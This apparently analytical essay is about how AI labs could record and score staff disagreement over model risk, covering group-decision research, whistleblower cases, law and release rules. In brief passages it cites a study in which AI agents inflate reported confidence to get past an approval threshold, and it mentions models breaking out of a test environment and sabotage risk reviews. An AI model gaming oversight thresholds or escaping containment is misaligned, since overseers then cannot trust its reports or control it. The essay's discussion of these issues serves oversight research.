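Even when nobody is afraid to speak, a meeting can miss evidence that only one person has. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose between three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every student had all the evidence, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of groups did. The students could have pooled what they knew, but they mostly talked about what they all knew.

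Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Suppose three analysts at a lab all know the same four reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows two worrying facts that the others don't. They start from even odds that the model is dangerous, and each worrying fact doubles the odds while each reassuring fact halves them. Each analyst therefore arrives at odds of 1 to 4 and reports a 20% probability of danger. Together they know six worrying facts and four reassuring ones, which makes the odds 4 to 1 and the probability 80%.

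Discussion may not reveal this. Suppose each analyst has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact all three know has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of coming up, but a fact only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, 2.6 reassuring facts and 1.8 worrying ones will come up, although most of the evidence is worrying.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile, where each member had only part of the information, were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Researchers design these puzzles to mislead, so the figure exaggerates how often ordinary meetings go wrong. But AI labs restrict who may see which test results, which divides the evidence in much the same way.

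### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A manager who wants more disagreement can tell someone to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. In related work, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. They may not take an opponent seriously when they know that she is acting and that no argument could change her mind.

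These experiments were short, and an assigned critic is still better than none. Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate challenged an expert's recommendation than when nobody did. A lab can therefore assign someone to argue against a release when everyone supports it. But if an analyst actually thinks the risk is 30%, the lab should hear from her rather than from a colleague assigned to argue her view.

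### Writing estimates down before the meeting

Suppose a boss believes a risk is 5%, and four analysts believe it is 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The average of the five estimates is 25%. If the boss speaks first and each analyst moves halfway towards him, the meeting hears 5%, 7.5%, 12.5%, 17.5% and 32.5%. The average falls to 15%, and the analyst at 60%, who may know something important, stands out less. If everyone writes down an estimate first, the lab keeps the original numbers and can ask the analyst at 60% to explain hers. METR raised the same problem when it complained that Anthropic had shown staff its own expectation in the Opus 4.6 survey.

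The hidden-profile example shows that collecting numbers isn't enough. All three analysts would write 20%, so any average would also be 20%, even though their combined evidence supports 80%. Each person should therefore also write down her main reasons, especially evidence she thinks others haven't seen.

The lab should also circulate the evidence before the estimates. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010) that people who learned at the start what the others preferred paid less attention to the information that followed. A sensible order is for staff to write their estimates and reasons privately, read each other's reasons, discuss them, and then write second estimates. The lab can later score both sets of estimates to learn whether its meetings make people more accurate.

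### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff will hesitate to write down an unwelcome estimate if they think it could cost them their savings. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign a promise never to disparage the company. He refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

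OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, saying it would release former employees from them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

Kokotajlo's willingness to risk $2 million made his warning more credible, because few people would do that for a concern they didn't hold. But a lab that hears only from people willing to take that risk will miss most of what its staff believe. If an employee with $2 million in shares thinks dissent carries a 5% chance of losing them, speaking up costs her $100,000 on average. A bonus of a few thousand dollars for accurate forecasts can't offset that.

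In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements with staff (ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). They alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later (Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

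### The "Right to Warn" letter and disputed dismissals

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws cover illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks, and to welcome open criticism. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* lists further demands, including anonymous channels that reach the board and regulators, and no retaliation against people who go public. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an anonymous channel if the company had an adequate one.

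OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that April. By his account, he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some board members after a security incident. He said that this angered management, that he received a formal warning for it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. The company's stated reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

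In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is trying to prove retaliation in court. He claims the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)) and that his work on guardrails for its chatbot Grok made him a target (Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026)).

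Neither outsiders nor colleagues know who is right in any of these cases, and an employee deciding whether to disagree with her boss may assume the worst.

A company can also weaken dissent without firing anyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies. The company gradually cuts a safety team's funding, and when the team's members complain publicly, it dissolves the team and says safety is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, but even a well-intentioned reorganisation can leave a dissenter without colleagues who understand her argument.

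### What the labs' channels cover

| Company | Reporting a broken rule | Recording a different estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anonymous reports of possible breaches of its safety policy | Criticism of draft risk reports, and a general forum for concerns |
| OpenAI | Misconduct reports, which investigators handle | "AI Safety Concerns", which staff can raise anonymously |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general channels | No published route |

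Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report of a possible breach, and at least one option is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those that turned out to be unfounded. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the detailed policy behind this channel doesn't cover every kind of lawbreaking or misconduct.

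None of that helps an analyst who thinks the company followed its policy but got the risk wrong. She could use the general forum, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes as a place to suggest safety improvements. A better route is the internal criticism of each risk report, which the chief executive sees before deciding and the board sees afterwards. At least 200 employees see the full report, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted one, so many people could object. But under the policy, critics aren't guaranteed a reply or asked for a probability.

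Of the three companies, only OpenAI has published a reporting policy that explicitly covers both misconduct and worries about risk. The version dated January 12, 2026 defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm (OpenAI, 2026). Its examples include inadequate safeguards and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

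OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. A misconduct report leads to fact-finding and, normally, an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or close the case if it concludes that the right people have already considered the matter. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation and that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

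That is reasonable, since a compliance officer can't tell whether 5% or 30% is the better estimate. But if the analyst's boss heard her argument before rejecting it, the review could end without anyone more senior seeing her estimate. OpenAI could easily fix this by recording her probability next to the official one and scoring both when the question resolves.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that DeepMind's staff could use the channels in Google's Code of Conduct, which forbids retaliation. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that Google has a history of conflicts with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. The best-known conflict involved Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics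 team and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation exempts "honest feedback or performance management". Companies need to be able to criticise poor work, but a manager could mark down a dissenting analyst by describing her forecasts as poor judgement. A track record gives her some protection, because her manager will find it harder to call her a bad forecaster if her forecasts have scored better than his over two years.

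### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for this situation. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against a "covered employee" who warns the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. FindLaw's text of the law requires the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

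A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*). The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Covered employees under SB 53 are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing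 the group.

The law makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large lab, but she can also sue for damages. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

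New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Legislators removed its whistleblower protections before passing it (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). But AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections in the final law, so a worried employee should check the text. New York's older, general whistleblower law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is more useful to many dissenters than SB 53 because it covers contractors and has no 50-victim threshold.

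The European Union's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. Those rules protect contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. OpenAI tells its European staff that they may report potential breaches even when how the law applies is unclear. They can go directly to the authorities, but the law protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

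The United States had no comparable federal law by mid-October 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It would protect AI staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger doesn't meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By October the House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's version had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

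Existing federal laws protect whistleblowers in particular cases. For example, employees of publicly traded companies can report securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about a model's risks. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law might not have protected an employee who had warned the government that OpenAI's models might break out of their test environment, as they did in July.

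### Whether an honest disagreement about probability counts

None of these laws sets a minimum probability. Suppose an analyst in California thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's safeguards would fail and let a terrorist make a biological weapon, while her boss says 5%. If she has test results to support her estimate, she probably has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is substantial. SB 53 should then protect her if she is a covered employee, even if she can't prove that her boss is wrong.

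If an employee puts the chance of an attack at 1% and a colleague puts it at 0.1%, her legal protection for speaking up is much less certain. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, but a court might decide that 1% isn't a "material" risk. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay silent because the harm from a new technology is hard to calculate.

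Timeline forecasts and disputes over capability thresholds are further from what the law covers. An analyst who thinks a model has crossed a threshold can report the company for failing to follow its own published framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the ban on misleading statements exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If the company weighed her evidence and honestly disagreed, it probably broke no rule. The EU's rules have much the same limit because they also depend on a possible breach.

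SB 53 also lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest hunch can therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that provision if her boss identifies and punishes her. OpenAI's policy arguably protects more, because it requires only a reasonable belief that a safety concern needs more attention. But that policy is a company's promise, and the company will usually be the first to decide whether it has kept it.

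Whistleblower laws also protect only staff who report a danger. An analyst who thinks the risk is 1% when her lab's safety team says 20% has no danger to report, so these laws don't help her. If she is right and keeps quiet, the lab's estimate will be too high. A lab that wants accurate forecasts has to protect her under its own rules.

### Rituals and floods

Sceptics of dissent channels worry that companies will thank people for their concerns and then do nothing. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know about, understand or trust their company's policy. The opposite worry is that staff will send so many complaints that nobody can find the important ones. The US State Department's Dissent Channel offers more than 50 years of evidence on both worries.

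The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to policy without going through their superiors. The channel is only for disagreement, and reports of fraud or lawbreaking go to the inspector general. The department's policy planning staff acknowledge each message within two working days, pass it to senior officials and normally send a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation against staff who use the channel.

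In April 1971, Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a telegram in which 20 of his colleagues condemned their government's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon's administration kept its policy and recalled Blood. The number of dissent messages fell from 28 in 1977 to five in 1982. In 2017, about 1,000 officials signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". A written ban on retaliation doesn't stop leaders from making dissent feel risky.

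In a better example, 23 officials at the U.S. embassy in Kabul warned on July 13, 2021 that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. Kabul fell on August 15. The department had already begun planning some of what the officials asked for, so it is hard to know how much difference they made. But unlike the Thiokol engineers' warning, theirs reached the head of the organization, a month before the collapse.

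The channel has therefore often been a ritual, but it has rarely been overloaded, because diplomats usually send only a handful of messages a year. A lab could handle far more. If 2,000 employees each sent one message a year and each message took two hours to review, two full-time reviewers could read them all. Staff who agree with an existing message could sign it instead of writing another.

False alarms are a more serious problem than the volume of warnings. If only one warning in 40 comes true, an executive who ignores them all will be right 97.5% of the time and may conclude that dissenters are cranks. Asking dissenters for a probability and a date would help. If 40 people each gave their warning a 2.5% chance of coming true, and one did, they would be perfectly calibrated as a group, and the lab would have no reason to think that the other 39 had raised false alarms.

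## Using forecasts in release decisions

An analyst who puts a risk at 5% and a boss who puts it at 1% would probably both call it unlikely. But a 5% risk can justify delaying a release when a 1% risk would not.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a lab could delay a release to improve a model's safeguards. The delay would cost 1 unit, which might stand for $100 million in lost sales, and would prevent a harm that would cost 50 units. If *p* is the chance of the harm, releasing now costs 50*p* on average and delaying costs 1, so the lab should delay when

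50 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 2%

Suppose a harmful release would cause a loss of 50 units, and a delay that removes the risk would cause a loss of 1. If the risk is 5%, releasing without the delay has an expected loss of 2.5 units, so delaying is better by 1.5. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is only 0.5 units, so delaying is worse by 0.5.

Executives who hear "unlikely" can't tell whether the probability is above or below 2%. Anthropic's risk ratings have the same drawback. In its August risk report, two of its four ratings rose, but neither went above "low". Its rating for automated research stayed at "low", though the company seemed noticeably less sure of it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. A probability could have shown the change, for example by rising from 0.5% to 1.5%.

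Delaying a release rarely eliminates a risk. If three more months would only cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the delay prevents 0.5 units of expected harm and isn't worthwhile. The lab therefore needs to forecast the risk both with and without the delay, and should delay if that would lower the risk by more than two percentage points.

Forecasters can't supply the figure of 50 units for the harm, because it depends on whose losses the lab counts. If the lab counts only its own fines and lost customers, the harm might be 5 units, and the break-even probability would rise to 20%. If it counts the losses of everyone an attack would hurt, the harm might be 1,000 units, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.1%. At probabilities that low, the lab can hardly tell from track records which forecasters to trust.

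### Forecasts that nobody ever tests

Suppose the lab adopts the 2% rule. An analyst who forecasts a 10% chance of harm stops the release, so nobody finds out whether the harm would have happened. If she forecasts 10% for every model, she stops every release and never gets a bad score. An analyst who wants to launch can say 1% when she believes 5%. The lab will score that forecast, but if her 5% estimate is right, there is a 95% chance that nothing will go wrong and she will look right.

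The lab's records will also contain outcomes only for forecasts below 2%. After ten years, the lab may know a good deal about how often events happen when its staff forecast 1%, but have no evidence on whether events they forecast at 10% happen 10% or 3% of the time.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an outsider wants to know whether a decision maker or an adviser is better informed, but sees the outcome only of the option the decision maker chose. In one case, one option is safe and the other is risky, much like holding a model back or releasing it. If the adviser has to commit to a recommendation first, a simple score eventually identifies the better informed of the two. The score is based only on whether the adviser's recommendation was right when the decision maker chose the risky option.

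No score of this kind works if the decision maker announces a recommendation before the analysts give theirs. An analyst may know that holding a model back was a mistake, but she can't prove it. A lab should therefore record its analysts' recommendations before its executives announce their own.

Even the score that works can encourage harmful decisions if people care only about winning. A well-informed executive whose adviser wrongly recommends a release can win by releasing the model, because the damage will prove the adviser wrong. For decisions made simultaneously between two options, Babichenko proved that no score can both identify the better informed person and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and tossing a coin already achieves half. Real executives care about more than beating their advisers, but a lab still shouldn't base executives' pay on such a contest.

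### Decision markets

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets. The organisers open a market to forecast the outcome of each option, choose the option with the best forecast and cancel all bets on the others.

A trader can profit by lying in a market that is used to make a decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but has discovered that solar's chance is only 33%. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, and she earns nothing. If she reports solar's true chance but claims that wind has none, the company chooses solar and cancels the wind market. She then expects to gain 0.11 Brier points for correcting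 the solar forecast, and her false forecast for wind is never scored.

Any scheme that scores only the forecast for the option the lab chooses can reward forecasters for misleading managers. Suppose an analyst discovers that a model is far more dangerous than her colleagues think. If her warning stops the release, her forecast for the release is never scored and she earns nothing for it. She could earn something by exaggerating the risks of waiting, so that the release goes ahead. Such a scheme does, however, protect forecasters whose warnings lead managers to fix a problem.

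Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule gives every trader in a decision market a reason to be honest about all the options if the decision maker always picks the one that looks best.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found that honesty requires the decision maker to leave every option some chance of being chosen. The organisers then divide each score by that chance:

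payment = score for the chosen option ÷ probability of choosing it

Suppose the company picks the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If the expert is honest, solar looks worse, and she has a 5% chance of collecting 20 times her 0.11 points. If she lies about wind, solar looks better, and she has a 95% chance of collecting 1.05 times her 0.11 points. Both are worth 0.11 points on average, so she gains nothing on solar by steering the decision. Her lie about wind now lowers her expected score, because the company might choose wind and score her forecast for it.

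The less likely the company is to choose an option, the more it may have to pay for a forecast about it. At $10,000 per Brier point, it could owe $200,000 for a forecast about an option with a 5% chance of being chosen, and $10 million if the chance was 0.1%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes how to run a decision market with tradable contracts, but using them doesn't change traders' expected payoffs, so the decision maker still has to randomise.

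A lab can't randomise its release decisions when a model is dangerous. If analysts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the lab released such models at random one time in 20, it would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe per decision to keep its forecasters honest. After 20 such decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Traders also wouldn't believe the lab's promise to randomise. Chen and colleagues concede that even a manager choosing between two software developers could not credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one.

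Their 2014 article proposes a second remedy, which doesn't use randomness. The decision maker asks a single expert which option to choose and pays her based on the outcome. In the break-even example, the lab could offer an analyst $50,000, deduct $1,000 if it delays the release, and deduct all $50,000 if it releases the model and the harm follows. Her expected pay is then highest if she recommends a delay exactly when she thinks the risk is above 2%.

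This works only if she doesn't otherwise care what the lab decides. If a delay would lower the value of her shares by more than $1,000, she may recommend a release even when the risk is above 2%. The lab also can't tell from her recommendation whether she thinks the risk is 3% or 30%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes this problem, noting that several wrong forecasts can earn the best score when scores depend on how well a decision turns out.

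### What a lab could safely leave to chance

A lab can randomise between options if it would be content with any of them. This is easiest when the lab grants access in stages. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in June that it was extending access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries. A lab doing something similar could draw lots to decide which 75 organisations got access first, or which 75 got a stricter safeguard. Staff would forecast how many misuse attempts would get through in each group, and the lab could score both forecasts because it would observe both groups.

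A lab could also choose randomly between two release dates it considered equally safe, or pick at random which models get an extra month of attacks by outside testers. Staff who expected the testers to find nothing in that month and staff who expected them to find a serious flaw would then both have a chance to be proved right.

The results would be less informative about a full release, because vetted organisations are unlikely to include the criminals a lab worries about. A month with little or no misuse among 150 of them is weak evidence about how millions of users would behave.

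### Forecasting the tests

The lab doesn't need to randomise anything if staff forecast results that it will see whatever it decides. For example, before outside testers attack a model's safeguards, each analyst can write down the chance that the testers will get through within two weeks. The lab runs the test before it decides on the release, so an analyst can't avoid a score by stopping the launch. The lab should also finish testing any model it holds back, in a secure environment if necessary, because otherwise people could avoid awkward results by getting the release cancelled early.

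Advance forecasts also reveal saturated tests, since everyone will predict that the model will pass them. Before testing, staff should write down how likely they think serious harm would be if the model passed and if it failed. An analyst who said 1% for a pass and 9% for a failure can't easily claim after a failure that the test never mattered.

The weak point is still the link between the test and the harm, which the lab can't score before the release.

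### Fixing the rule and separating the roles

Leaders should set the break-even probability before seeing the forecast, because otherwise they can choose one that permits what they already wanted. They should also decide beforehand how to combine forecasts. If four analysts say 1% and a fifth says 10%, the median is 1% and the mean is 2.8%, so a lab that releases only when the risk is below 2% would release if it used the median but not if it used the mean. The mean fits the break-even calculation better if the lab trusts all five equally, because the calculation depends on average losses.

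A fixed threshold can tempt forecasters to adjust their forecasts to meet it. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analysed AI agents that must report their confidence before a person lets them act. An agent rewarded both for accurate confidence and for acting autonomously will inflate its confidence on some tasks to get past the approval threshold.

The same mathematics applies to staff. Suppose an analyst who wants to launch believes the risk is 5%, and the lab releases models only if the reported risk is below 2%. If she reports 1.9%, she loses only about $10 on average at $10,000 per Brier point. Under the logarithmic score at the same rate, she would lose about $180, which is a stronger deterrent but still trivial compared with a launch bonus. Lovén and colleagues nevertheless found that, under their main conditions, a sharp threshold was the overseer's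 best rule. One remedy they propose is to separate the roles, so that whoever reports the confidence gains nothing from approval.

Separating forecasting from release decisions at a lab means choosing forecasters whose pay, budget and promotion don't depend on the launch. This rules out much of the product team, and also safety staff whose funding grows when models look dangerous. Some forecasters may have to come from unrelated teams or from outside the company. Executives can then decide that a 5% risk is worth taking, but they can't change the estimate. Anthropic's policy doesn't separate the two jobs at the top, because the same two executives judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what to do about it.

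Leaders will sometimes have good reasons to overrule a forecast. They may know about a competitor's plans or a benefit that the forecasters didn't consider. The lab should make them publish whether they disagree with the probability or with how the harms and benefits were weighed. If they disagree with the probability, they should state their own, and the lab should score it alongside everyone else's. Anthropic already promises to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. Requiring a probability as well would make it harder for an executive to present a different appetite for risk as a disagreement about the evidence.

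### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have less reason than employees to agree with a company's chief executive. Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer who seems likely to favor the company, but Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

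Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report could require outside review. That isn't certain, because the announcement was about the company's pace of progress, not a particular model.

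The policy sensibly bars reviewers and their bosses from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they assess whether the public redactions are justified. They can't publish confidential information, but may otherwise criticise the company freely. The company still has a good deal of control, because much of the evidence about an unreleased model is confidential and a reviewer may want to be invited back.

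A bigger weakness is that outside reviewers get the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They receive it up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to schedule outside review before the board's and the Trust's, but the executives would still have decided first.

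Criticism that arrives after a model's release can still correct the record. Anthropic first tried this kind of outside review in 2025, with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later draft. METR (2026) expected another correction after its review in May. People were already using the model by then, so these reviews could improve Anthropic's explanation for releasing it but could not change the decision.

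At a White House meeting on December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each will also form an internal team to monitor its models' safety. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

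Companies that hire their own auditors can also replace them. Anthropic's policy advises against reviewers whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A new firm that audited only AI labs would fail that test, and so might some of the most knowledgeable candidates. An auditor who only confirms that staff followed a procedure won't make anyone's forecasts more accurate. Auditors would help more if they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the company's, so that the board could compare the two.

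President Trump's executive order in June set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much risk the government would accept.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on March 1. Its leaders worry that criminals will use the model within six months for a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage. Delaying for three months to improve the safeguards would cost $100 million. In January they file a written rule with the board that they will delay if, according to the mean forecast, a delay would lower the chance of an attack by more than two percentage points.

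Eight forecasters with no stake in the launch read the same evidence, write down their estimates and reasons privately, discuss them and then revise. On average, they give outside testers a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards within two weeks. They also estimate the chance of an attack:

| | Release now | Release after three months |
|---|---|---|
| If the testers succeed | 9% | 1.5% |
| If the testers fail | 1% | 0.5% |
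| Overall | 3.4% | 0.8% |

Waiting lowers the risk by 2.6 points overall, so without a test the lab should delay. But if the testers fail, waiting lowers the risk by only half a point, so the lab should release. Two weeks of testing costs about $15 million in lost time but reduces the combined expected cost of delay and attacks from $140 million to about $103 million, so the lab runs the test.

The testers succeed on the ninth day. A forecaster who had said 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, and one who had said 10% gets 0.81. Waiting would now lower the risk by 7.5 points, so under the rule, the lab delays the release.

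The chief executive disagrees. She expects a competitor to release a similar model in April and thinks criminals would use that one instead, so she thinks waiting would lower the risk by only one point. The lab requires her to publish this argument and give a probability that the competitor will release by April 30. She says 80%. An outside reviewer, who wrote down an estimate before seeing anyone else's, thinks waiting would lower the risk by five points. The board reads both arguments and backs the delay. Meanwhile, the lab gives 100 vetted security firms access to the model and draws lots to decide which 50 go first.

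The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

| Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Set the costs and the rule first | Sound arithmetic, but no known trial at a lab |
| Write estimates privately before discussion | Good, from experiments on group decisions |
| Choose forecasters by track record | Good for world events within a year, weak for catastrophic risks |
| Use forecasters with no stake in the launch | Theory, and the optimism of Google's project teams |
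| Forecast test results | People have forecast AI benchmarks with mixed success, but there is no known trial in release decisions |
| Draw lots for staged access | Randomised trials are a proven method, but this use is untested |
| Make leaders publish a number when they disagree | None |
| Bring in an outside reviewer before the decision | METR found real errors at Anthropic, but only after release |

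In June the testers attack the improved safeguards for two weeks without breaking them, and the lab releases the model. Nobody will ever know whether 9% was the right estimate for March, but the lab can score its forecasters on both rounds of testing and on misuse among the first 50 firms. It can also score the chief executive on her forecast of her competitor's release date. It will have those scores before it has to decide about the next model.
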